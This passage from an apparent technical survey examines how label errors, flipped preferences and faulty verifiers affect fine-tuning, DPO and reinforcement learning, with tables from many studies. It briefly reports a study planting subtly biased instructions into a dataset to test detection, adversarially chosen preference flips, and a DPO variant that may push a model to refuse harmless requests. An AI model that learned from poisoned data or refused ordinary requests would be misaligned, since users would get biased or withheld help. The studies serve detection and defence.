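Take the earlier example in which 90 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, so the best reward gap is 2.20. If that gap is the only parameter, the second derivative of the loss there is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. At that point, a label for A has a gradient of −0.1 and a label for B has a gradient of 0.9. The influence function then estimates that flipping one label from A to B changes the gap by

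(−0.1 − 0.9) / (100 × 0.09) = −0.111.

Exact retraining gives a change of −0.106. To apply the strong-convexity bound, the developer must limit the gap, because the curvature approaches zero as the gap grows. With a limit of 5 in either direction, γ is about 0.0066 and G is about 0.99, so the bound 2G/(γn) is 3.0, about 28 times the size of the actual change.

The next table compares the estimate with exact retraining for larger changes.

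| Change to the 100 labels | Estimated change in gap | Exact change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 label from A to B | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Flip 10 | −1.11 | −0.81 |
| Flip 20 | −2.22 | −1.35 |
| Flip 40 | −4.44 | −2.20 |
| Remove 1 label for B | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Remove 5 | +0.50 | +0.69 |
| Remove 9 | +0.90 | +2.30 |
| Remove 10 | +1.00 | infinite |

After 20 flips, the estimate predicts no preference for A, although 70 of the 100 labels still favour it. For removals, the estimate is too small, because the curvature falls as the gap grows and each further removal has a larger effect. An influence estimate is therefore not a bound on the actual change. In the last row, the estimate is 1.00, but the actual change has no limit.

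### Approximating the Hessian of a large model

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three substitutes for the full Hessian. GradSim replaces it with the identity matrix, so it only measures how similar two gradients are. TrackStar uses correlations between the entries of compressed gradients in place of curvature. K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one with a trillion. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output gradients vary independently.

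Developers can also avoid storing the Hessian. The conjugate gradient method solves Hx = g by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H, which needs only ordinary gradient calculations. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) applied this method to the LoRA weights of a model with a billion parameters. These weights numbered about 1.2 million, or 0.12% of the total.

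Most methods also need damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Without it, the inverse of the curvature matrix H may not exist or may be enormous, because a network's loss can be flat or even curve downward in some directions. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, H⁻¹ multiplies the gradient by 10,000, but damping of 0.01, the value Fein and Aranguiz-Dias chose, reduces the multiplier to 99. The estimate then behaves as if a penalty held the weights near their trained values, although real retraining might move them a long way in flat directions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such adjustments shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example.

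### Scoring the estimates

The most direct way to check an estimate of an example's influence is to remove the example, retrain, and compare the result with the estimate. In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for the 30 most influential examples in each of three image-classification setups. Koh and Liang's estimates correlated poorly with the real changes. Instead of relying on the final model, Tan and colleagues' method, Diff-In, estimates how removing an example would alter each training step and adds up the differences.

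Researchers also tested the effect of a whole group of bad examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a corrupted version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then subtracted the estimated effect of the bad examples from the model's weights. Performance rose by 8.2% over the corrupted model and came within 2.4 percentage points of a model retrained without those examples. This result is encouraging for removing the effect of known errors, but the errors still have to be found first.

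Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring examples have relevant content. They trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For each case, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

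With the best method, the share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives in the largest model. For facts it was at most 35%. These shares are far above chance, since few sentences mention any given fact. But all the top results of an ordinary keyword search contained reflexives, so influence functions are not always the best way to find relevant text.

The estimates could be right even if the share is low, because a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Filtering out the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model had probably learned some of its answers indirectly. The study used one random seed and did not test whether removing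 the ten sentences would change the output by the estimated amount.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text and scored every document for its influence on toxic completions. They then removed between 1% and 50% of the documents, starting with the highest scores, and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 21%, and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%.

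Part of the problem was that common words such as "the" contributed to high influence scores, and a single score for a long document could hide one toxic sentence. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. Their full method reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten, but it also penalized the model for predicting the flagged tokens, so the improvement does not come from better scores alone.

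Redundancy is another likely cause. If a model learns the same insult from 1,000 documents, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each can have a low influence score. Removing 100 may not help much either, because 900 remain. The sum of the individual scores can therefore badly understate the effect of removing all 1,000. Consistent noise is redundant in this way, which makes it harder to find with influence scores than a few unrelated errors.

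In the best available test on preference data, removing harmful pairs had a small and uncertain benefit. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a reward model based on LLaMA-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They ranked the pairs by their average influence on the loss for 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful, and retrained. The ranking requires a finished model, unlike methods that reweight examples during training. Removing the worst 10% raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on all the pairs, but the gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, sampling error alone is about 3 percentage points in either direction.

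Accounting for curvature helped identify harmful pairs but not helpful ones. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was about as good as random removal at finding harmful pairs. But removing the 30% of pairs it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the influence function's choices reduced it to 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias had discarded the original posts to save computation, so some labels may have looked wrong only because the model wasn't given the posts being summarized.

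### Fine-tuning as a nearly linear model

Influence estimates should work better when a model's output is almost a linear function of its parameters. This is more likely in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because the weights often stay close to their starting values θ₀. In that case

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀).

Fine-tuning then amounts to regression with fixed features, where the features of a prompt are the entries of ∇f_θ₀(x). Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, analyse this case for a squared loss. Their solution has a useful consequence for noise. If errors change the training labels by a vector δ, the predictions on the training prompts change by exactly

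K(K + σI)⁻¹δ.

K contains the dot products between the features of every pair of training prompts, I is the identity matrix, and σ is the strength of the regularization. The effects of separate label errors add up exactly. The matrix in front of δ also shortens every vector, so the predictions on the training prompts can't change by more than the labels did (the map from labels to these predictions has a Lipschitz constant below 1). Removing an example also changes K, so the effects of removals add up only approximately.

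Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested how linear a real model is by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA on two tasks: classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical (CoLA) and classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). They varied λ, the weight of a penalty on distance from the starting parameters.

| Task | λ | Distance from start | Output gap to linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
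| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| CoLA | 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% |
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

Keeping the model close to its starting point helped, but less than the theory might suggest. On SST-2, the strongest penalty reduced the distance by 88% but the gap by only 39%. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was still 0.32, which by Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation distance of up to 0.4. For this task, adding up the effects of single examples would give a rough estimate at best.

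Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also measured how Lipschitz ratios change with distance from the starting parameters. At each of ten distances, they made 100 versions of the CoLA model by adding random changes of that length to its parameters. For each version, they took 1,000 pairs of inputs and divided the difference in output by the difference in input. The largest ratio rose by 1.7%, from 0.0207 at the start to 0.0211 at a distance of 0.174, the farthest that fine-tuning had moved the parameters. A second setup with fewer trained layers gave a similar increase, from 0.0145 to 0.0147.

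These ratios concern inputs, so they measure sensitivity to the prompt, not to the training data, and they do not estimate the constants in the paper's theorems, which concern changes in the parameters. Random directions are also a mild test, because with about 37,000 trained LoRA parameters, a random step typically has only 1/190 of its length along any one chosen direction, whereas training moves the parameters in directions that change the output.

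Long training weakens the linear approximation. Even with a strong penalty, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' upper bound on the gap between the model and its linear approximation grows in proportion to training time. Diff-In's worst-case error grows faster, with the cube of the number of steps. These bounds may be pessimistic. When Tan and colleagues used Diff-In to select images from ImageNet, the selected data were about as useful after 200 epochs (passes through the data) as after 50, although this doesn't measure the error of Diff-In's estimates.

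### Variation between training runs

Two training runs on identical data usually produce different models, because the order of the examples and any random starting values differ. So an influence score from one run may not hold for the next. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images, and the influence score of one of those images changed greatly.

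Retraining has the same weakness when used to judge estimates. If the standard deviation between random seeds is 2.61 points, as Fu and colleagues found, detecting a one-point effect with 80% probability would take about 107 runs with the suspect examples and 107 without them.

Panda and colleagues therefore define the influence of the suspect examples by how easily one could tell runs trained with them from runs trained without them. Suppose some measurement, such as the loss on a test example, is normally distributed in both sets of runs, with the same spread. The influence μ is then the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the removal 26% of the time at μ = 1 and 91% of the time at μ = 3. Panda and colleagues prove that the general case approaches this one when training consists of many small, similar steps.

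Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE algorithm uses variation within a single run as a substitute for variation between runs. At intervals during training, it compares the test example's gradient with the average gradient of batches that contain the suspect examples and with that of batches that don't. The measurements within a run are not fully independent, and training a second model alongside the first reduces this dependence but does not remove it.

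On handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong, f-INE found 3.83% more of the errors than ordinary influence functions on average, but only 0.05% more than TracIn, an older method that adds up gradient similarities during training. The difference was larger for a language model. Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to LIMA, a small instruction dataset, and used it to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, against 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. A developer who read only that top 20% would still miss up to 20 of the 50 planted examples. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between runs, though this figure is rough because there were only three seeds.

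## Experiments with random label errors and flipped preferences

Researchers measure the effect of noise directly by corrupting a known share of a dataset, retraining, and comparing the result with a model trained on the original data. These experiments need no assumptions about the loss or its gradients, but most report only a test score, and the policy can change without changing that score.

### Wrong labels and misspelt inputs

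*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares errors in the answers with errors in the prompts. Three models released between 2019 and 2024, GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, were trained to classify 10,000 Yelp reviews as positive or negative, answer 10,000 questions about short passages, and translate 20,000 English sentences into French. For label noise, a share of the examples got the opposite sentiment label or an unrelated answer or translation. For input noise, a share of the prompts got typos in about 10% of their words, or grammatical errors such as "the food were terrible" in about 15%. Each score comes from 1,000 clean test examples.

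The table gives the scores for wrong labels. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and BLEU similarly measures the overlap of short word sequences between a model's translation and a correct one.

| Task | Model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
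| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Qwen2's sentiment accuracy falls faster as label noise increases. Raising the share of flipped labels from 0% to 20% lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, going from 20% to 30% lowers it by another 9.1, and going from 30% to 40% lowers it by another 23.9. At 40%, the model is only a little better than guessing, although 60% of its training labels are still correct.

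Typing and grammatical errors did almost no harm. Across all 54 combinations of model, task, error type and noise rate, the largest loss was 2.0 points, and many scores rose slightly. GPT-2's score on questions rose the most, from 35.5 to 44.0, when 40% of the prompts had typing errors. That rise is probably due to chance in a single run, because the scores at 20% and 30% were just below the clean score.

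Total variation distance can't predict this contrast, because a few typos in an example increase the distance as much as a wrong label does.

Wrong labels also did less damage when they differed from one another. When unrelated French sentences replaced the correct translations in 40% of the examples, the two larger models lost only about 2 BLEU points, perhaps because the correct translations share a pattern and the wrong sentences don't. In sentiment classification, every error pushes the model toward the same alternative. Question answering fits this explanation less well, since Qwen2 lost 18 points with random answers.

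### How much a single run can show

Llama-2's scores do not fall steadily as noise increases. Its sentiment accuracy was one point higher with 30% of labels flipped than with clean labels, a difference within the sampling error for 1,000 test reviews. Its score on questions fell to 52.2 at 30% noise but was 73.9 at 40%, a difference far too large for sampling error to explain.

Repeating the sentiment experiment at 40% flips with three other random seeds gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. With clean labels, the same three seeds gave between 94.0% and 94.5%. The noise widened the spread between runs from 0.5 to 68.5 percentage points. Guessing would score about 50%, so the worst model either reversed many labels or often wrote something other than the two labels.

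The four runs at 40% flips, including the original, average 73%, which describes none of them well. Their standard deviation is about 31 points. If that figure is right, estimating the average to within 5 points would take about 150 runs. A developer who trains one model on data this noisy could get almost any result, and that result would be little help in predicting a second run.

The same doubt applies to the rest of the table, because nearly every figure in it comes from one run. The table is enough to show that wrong labels are worse than typing errors, since this holds for all three models and all three tasks. But it doesn't establish that larger models are more robust, or the exact shape of any one curve. Qwen2's losses at 20% and 30% flips look orderly, but another seed might have put the 40% figure at 85 or at 30.

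### Which layers change

The study also compares the hidden states of the clean and noisy models using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is 1 when a layer arranges the test examples the same way in both models, apart from rotation and scale, and near 0 when the two arrangements are unrelated. The early layers stayed similar. The later layers, which hold more of the information needed for the task, changed most, except in Qwen2 on translation. Attention patterns changed little.

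Random seeds do not explain these differences. Two models trained on clean data with different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.89, while the noisy models in the same comparison had a CKA between 0.11 and 0.42. But the pattern doesn't prove that noise acts mainly on the later layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before it, so small changes in every layer would accumulate and also make the differences largest near the end. Swapping single layers between a clean and a noisy model could distinguish between the two explanations.

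The hidden states had changed even for test examples on which the clean and noisy models agreed. For Qwen2 on sentiment with 40% of labels flipped, final-layer CKA between the two models was 0.61 for reviews they labeled the same way and 0.26 for the others.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Of the three models, only GPT-2 had all its parameters trained. The other two used LoRA on weights compressed to four bits each, so differences between models could come from the training method instead of the model. As a check, GPT-2 was also trained on sentiment with LoRA. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning, a gap smaller than the sampling error.

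According to the study's review of earlier work, however, Yeachan Kim, Junho Kim and SangKeun Lee found in 2024 that LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning when 20% to 60% of labels were wrong. They attributed this to the small number of trained parameters, which leaves less room to memorize individual errors. Both results could be right if GPT-2 memorized little because it went through its 10,000 reviews only three times. The GPT-2 result also comes from one run of each method on one small model, which is too little evidence to outweigh a broader comparison.

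### Errors that depend on the example

An appendix to the study reports that flipping 40% of the labels at random lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 9 points, to 82.3%. Flipping the same number of labels on influential examples lowered it by almost 16 points, to 75.5%.

The main results give the second figure. If the GPT-2 result is based on influential examples, the Qwen2 and Llama-2 results may be too, and truly random flips would then have done less harm than the table suggests.

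Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues reported in 2022 that BERT, a text encoder from 2018, performed well despite artificial random label errors but much less well with realistic errors that depended on the text.

In simulations, Luo and colleagues generated preferences from a known linear reward, flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, and measured the angle between the learned reward direction and the true one. The flips were random in one version and depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference in the other.

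| Training method | Angle, random flips | Angle, feature-dependent flips | Relative error, random flips | Relative error, feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.383 | 0.591 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Robust DPO | 0.383 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

If the angles are in radians, the direction of the rewards learned by ordinary DPO was off by about 22 degrees when flips were random and 34 degrees when they depended on a feature. Robust DPO, the unbiased correction for a single flip rate, brought the rewards closer to the right size but left the directional error unchanged. It therefore reduced the total error much less when flips depended on a feature.

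### Filtering and reweighting supervised data

Earlier methods for noisy supervised data judged each example separately. LAFT (2023) sorted examples into clean, ambiguous and noisy groups by whether their labels agreed with ChatGPT's, then trained on each group differently. RobustFT (2024) extended this kind of training to open-ended answers. Ghiasvand and colleagues group RobustFT with methods that detect and relabel suspect responses, typically using another model or a clean reference set. Such methods would miss any mistakes that the model or reference set shares with the data.

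REALM, a method from Ghiasvand and colleagues, weights labels by how reliable each annotator seems. They tested it with Flan-T5, a family of small language models, on datasets with real crowd labels. When the 250-million-parameter model was trained to detect personal attacks from one label per comment, REALM raised accuracy from 84.7% under plain training to 92.4%. With every available label for each comment, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid and Skene's method and 96.3% for training on the reference labels.

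These gains are probably larger than an ordinary project would see, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool only from the annotators who agreed least and most with the reference labels. On GoEmotions, whose trained raters are about equally good, REALM changed accuracy by −0.2 to +0.4 points.

The same study also simulated three annotators who each labelled a third of a multiple-choice dataset. In the hardest version, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two were each right 10% of the time, so about 63% of all labels were wrong. The next table shows the results for the 780-million-parameter model when errors were spread evenly over the wrong options.

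| Benchmark | Options per question | Correct labels | Plain training on noisy labels | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 67.8% | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| ARC | 4 | 64.8% | 53.7% | 57.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 71.6% | 61.4% | 69.7% |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 71.3% | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| PIQA | 2 | 77.8% | 26.3% | 76.5% |

The noise rate is the same in every row, but plain training lowers accuracy by anywhere from 10 points to more than 50. With four options, the right answer still gets 37% of the labels and each wrong one about 21%. With two options, the single wrong answer gets 63%, and the model learns to choose it. On PIQA, its accuracy falls from 77.8% with correct labels to 26.3%, close to the 22.2% it would get by reversing every answer. When more than half the labels are wrong, the number of wrong options that share the errors matters more than the noise rate.

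REALM's recovery on PIQA probably depends on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Judged by the labels alone, the good annotator would look unreliable, because the two bad annotators are consistent with each other. But if the model already favored the right answers, its predictions would match the good annotator's labels more closely.

Ghiasvand and colleagues repeated the test with "systematic" errors, in which each annotator made a predictable kind of mistake. Plain training then scored 75.6% on PIQA, compared with 26.3% when errors were evenly spread. The two scores should have matched, because each PIQA question has two options and therefore only one wrong answer. Most likely, the rule for shifting labels sometimes produced the right answer, so this version contained fewer errors. On ARC, OpenBookQA and RiddleSense, where every question has four or five options, the type of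 error made little difference to plain training.

Training the 250-million-parameter model for five times as many steps lowered plain fine-tuning's accuracy on ARC from 42.3% to 40.1% and increased REALM's lead from 2.0 to 3.3 points. This fits the idea that models learn the common pattern first and memorize individual errors later.

### DPO and its variants at known flip rates

Several groups have flipped the labels on a known share of preference pairs and compared ordinary DPO with corrected versions of it. The researchers who ran each comparison below had also designed one of the methods tested.

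Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, with three seeds per flip rate. A separate reward model compared each model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two models did equally well. They gave robust DPO and label smoothing the true flip rate. PLC-DPO, a 2026 method, mixes the loss for each pair with the loss for the same pair with its label reversed, in proportions that depend on the model's margin.

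| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Label smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO at every flip rate, as one would expect if smoothing acts like a second round of flips. Robust DPO recovered between about a third and most of what ordinary DPO lost to the flips. Neither method has a figure for clean data, because both are the same as ordinary DPO when the flip rate is zero.

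The last two methods show no decline, though neither reliably identifies the flipped pairs. Reliability weighting flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11% to 13% of the correct pairs. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, at least when Luo and colleagues recomputed them on the final model. At a flip rate of 10%, PLC-DPO still won 53.7% of comparisons and label smoothing 43.9%. The accuracy of the corrections doesn't explain this gap, and neither does the amount, since PLC-DPO put about 11% of the weight on reversed labels, nearly the same as label smoothing.

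Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on data with no added flips, so some of their advantage must come from something other than correcting added errors, such as correcting mistakes already in UltraFeedback or producing a better-regularized policy. In the simulations, where the original labels contained no flips, reliability weighting raised the relative error slightly, from 0.162 to 0.178.

Of the results here, the PLC-DPO figures come closest to an independent test. Luo and colleagues ran PLC-DPO with its published settings on its designers' own benchmark. For reliability weighting, they chose the settings using one run with 20% of preferences flipped, then kept those settings for all the other runs.

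In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023. Their method limits the influence of pairs with a very high loss, and after the first 30% of training it partly reverses a few pairs that the model strongly contradicts. The table shows the share of responses that the safety classifier MD-Judge marked as unsafe, and the win rate according to GPT-4.1 mini. Dr. DPO is the distributionally robust method from 2024.

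| Method | Unsafe, no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| Label smoothing | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% | 45.3% | 42.7% |
| Robust DPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 65.7% | 46.5% | 43.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% | 59.9% | 55.1% |

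Before training, 73.3% of the model's responses were unsafe. Ordinary DPO reduced this by 16 percentage points with the original labels, but by only 4 when 30% of them were flipped. With the same share flipped, CompassDPO kept most of its benefit.

Most of the difference between the methods was there before any flips, though. With no flips, CompassDPO's unsafe share is 44 points below ordinary DPO's, while flipping 30% of the preferences raises ordinary DPO's share by only 12 points. The flips lowered CompassDPO's win rate more than ordinary DPO's (4.8 points against 2.4), although CompassDPO's started much higher. The table gives one figure per setting without error bars, so small differences mean little.

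Liu and colleagues also report results for larger models on unaltered data, where a correction can either hurt or help. With Llama-3-8B, label smoothing lowered the win rate from 69.2% to 59.5%, and robust DPO raised it to 82.1%. Robust DPO keeps pushing the two responses in a pair apart long after ordinary DPO has slowed down, which may simply have made the model refuse more often. More refusals would raise the win rate on a test made up mostly of harmful requests, but users with harmless requests may not welcome them.

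### Noise above one half

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested much higher noise levels. They took a reward model's preference probabilities for UltraFeedback as the truth and mixed them with the reversed probabilities at rates of 0%, 30% and 60%. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains the model for the worst error in each preference probability within a chosen radius, but makes no allowance for errors in the prompts or responses. The table gives the average reward of the trained Phi-3-mini models under the same reward model.

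| Method | No noise | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| Dr. DPO | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, small radius (0.008) | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, medium radius (0.03) | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, large radius (0.1) | 781 | 656 | 499 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO does best at every noise level on measures from the reward model, but in their own results ordinary DPO and Dr. DPO both score higher at 30% noise. The large radius also scores clearly lower on clean data, at 781 against 877.

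At 60% noise, the labels favour the worse response in most pairs. No method can detect from these labels alone that most are reversed, so DPO-PRO's advantage there must come from learning less from them. A model not trained on this data might do better still. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO was slightly worse than ordinary DPO at 0 and 30% noise, and slightly better at 60%.

In a second task, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme. Without noise, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won only 35.3%, the largest loss in performance on clean data in any of these studies. At 30% noise, ordinary DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Flipping labels should not improve a method by almost 30 points, so it seems more likely that the rise came from large variation between runs or a small test set. In that case, the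 size of DPO-PRO's loss on clean data is uncertain too.

### Flips that someone chooses

Random flips are a milder test than a deliberate attack, because an attacker would use the same number of flips where they matter most. In experiments on three preference datasets, Yang and colleagues found that removing the most sensitive pairs helps most when the attacker has concentrated on those pairs. A softer version of this defence keeps every pair but gives the sensitive ones less weight, which loses less information but also removes less of the attack's effect. They tested log-linear policies and ran only preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones.

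Flips in obvious cases can be easier to repair than random ones. When Luo and colleagues restricted the simulated flips to comparisons with a clear winner, reliability weighting flagged 95% of the flips and fewer than 1% of the correct labels. In the language model experiment, where the flips were random and many of the preferences were close, it flagged only 30% of the flips.

### The shape of the measured curves

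Many of the theoretical bounds grow in proportion to the noise rate ε. The measured losses follow several different shapes.

- They are nearly flat for typing errors, for Llama-2 on translation, and for PLC-DPO and reliability weighting up to 30% flips.
- They are roughly linear for GPT-2 on questions and for the unsafe share under ordinary DPO in the CompassDPO experiments.
- They accelerate for Qwen2 on sentiment. Ordinary DPO's win rate against its clean version also falls faster after 20% flips, by 7.2 points instead of about 4, but three seeds are too few to be sure of the difference.
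- For Qwen2 on questions, most of the loss comes before 30%, and the last 10 points of noise cost little.

These results are consistent with an upper bound of Lε, which requires only that the loss stay on or below a straight line. The loss curve can be flat, bend upward or level off and still meet that requirement. For Qwen2 on sentiment, a line that rises by 0.92 points of accuracy for each percentage point of noise lies on or above every measured loss. It matches the measured loss at 40% noise, but at 20% it allows a loss of 18 points, while the measured loss was 3.7.

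Extrapolating from low noise to high noise is dangerous because the slope measured at low noise does not limit how steeply performance can fall at higher noise. A developer who saw a loss of 3.7 points with 20% of preferences flipped and assumed a linear relationship would expect a loss of 7.4 points at 40%, about a fifth of the actual loss.

How the effect of flipped labels grows with the flip rate ε also depends on the measure. If a sentiment model matches the label frequencies, as in the earlier example with two responses, its policy changes steadily as ε rises, but its accuracy holds until ε reaches one half. This changes if the gap between the two logits for each review also has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. At 20% flips the average gap is 1.39, and few errors are large enough to reverse the answer. At 40% the average gap is only 0.41, and many errors are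 large enough. The resulting accuracies are 92%, 80% and 66% at 20%, 30% and 40% flips, fairly close to Qwen2's 90.7%, 81.6% and 57.7%. Because the standard deviation could be adjusted to fit these results, the calculation only illustrates, and does not test, how a steady change in the policy can produce an accelerating loss in accuracy.

For the earlier pair with a 90% preference, flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the preference labels reduces the best reward gap from 2.20 to 1.52, 1.05 and 0.66. The gap shrinks most over the first 10% of flips, whereas the win rate of the DPO models, if anything, fell fastest at the highest flip rates.

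Testing the bounds properly would require the constants G and γ for the trained model, or at least the distance between the clean and noisy policies. None of these flip experiments reports either. Their lowest noise rate for a language model is 10%, whereas careful audits of some datasets find error rates of a few per cent. The curves are therefore least informative at the noise rates many developers face.

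## Experiments with faulty rewards in reinforcement learning

Two papers reach opposite conclusions about verifiers that make mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed the verdicts on 20% of groups of answers during training, and the final score fell by less than one percentage point. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave the verifier wrong reference answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Much of the conflict comes from the difference between random misjudgments and a wrong answer key, which rewards the same mistake every time.

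### What random errors do to the reward

Let FP be the verifier's false positive rate (ρ₀ in the earlier notation) and FN its false negative rate (ρ₁). If the true reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

r(1 − FN) + (1 − r)FP = FP + J · r, where J = 1 − FP − FN.

With FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.3, J is 0.5. Right answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong answers 0.2, so the gap between them is half what it would be without noise. The average observed reward still rises with accuracy, but more slowly. A policy that is right 40% of the time receives 0.4 on average, and one that is right 60% of the time receives 0.5.

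Training follows the gradient of the average reward. FP is a constant, so it drops out and leaves J times the clean gradient. When J is positive, the expected direction of learning is the same as with a perfect verifier. When J is 0, the verdicts carry no information about correctness. With FP = 0.6 and FN = 0.5, J is −0.1, and training favours wrong answers because they earn 0.6 on average, while right answers earn 0.5.

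Individual verdicts are much less reliable than the average. With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the verifier scores a right answer above a wrong one in 56% of comparisons, scores it below in 6%, and gives both the same reward in 38%. Training therefore needs more answers to find the right direction in which to update the model.

Random errors can also lower the accuracy that training finally reaches. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) with clean rewards and by e^(J/β) with noisy ones. If the reference policy is right half the time and β = 0.25, the best policy is right 98% of the time with clean rewards and 88% with J = 0.5. More training cannot close this gap, but the earlier bound for reward errors limits it:

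total variation distance ≤ tanh((FP + FN)/(4β)) ≤ (FP + FN)/(4β).

With a penalty, the output therefore changes by at most a constant times the total error rate. Without one, the best policy is always right for any positive J and always wrong for any negative J. A tiny change in the error rates near J = 0 can then change the policy completely, so no such constant exists.

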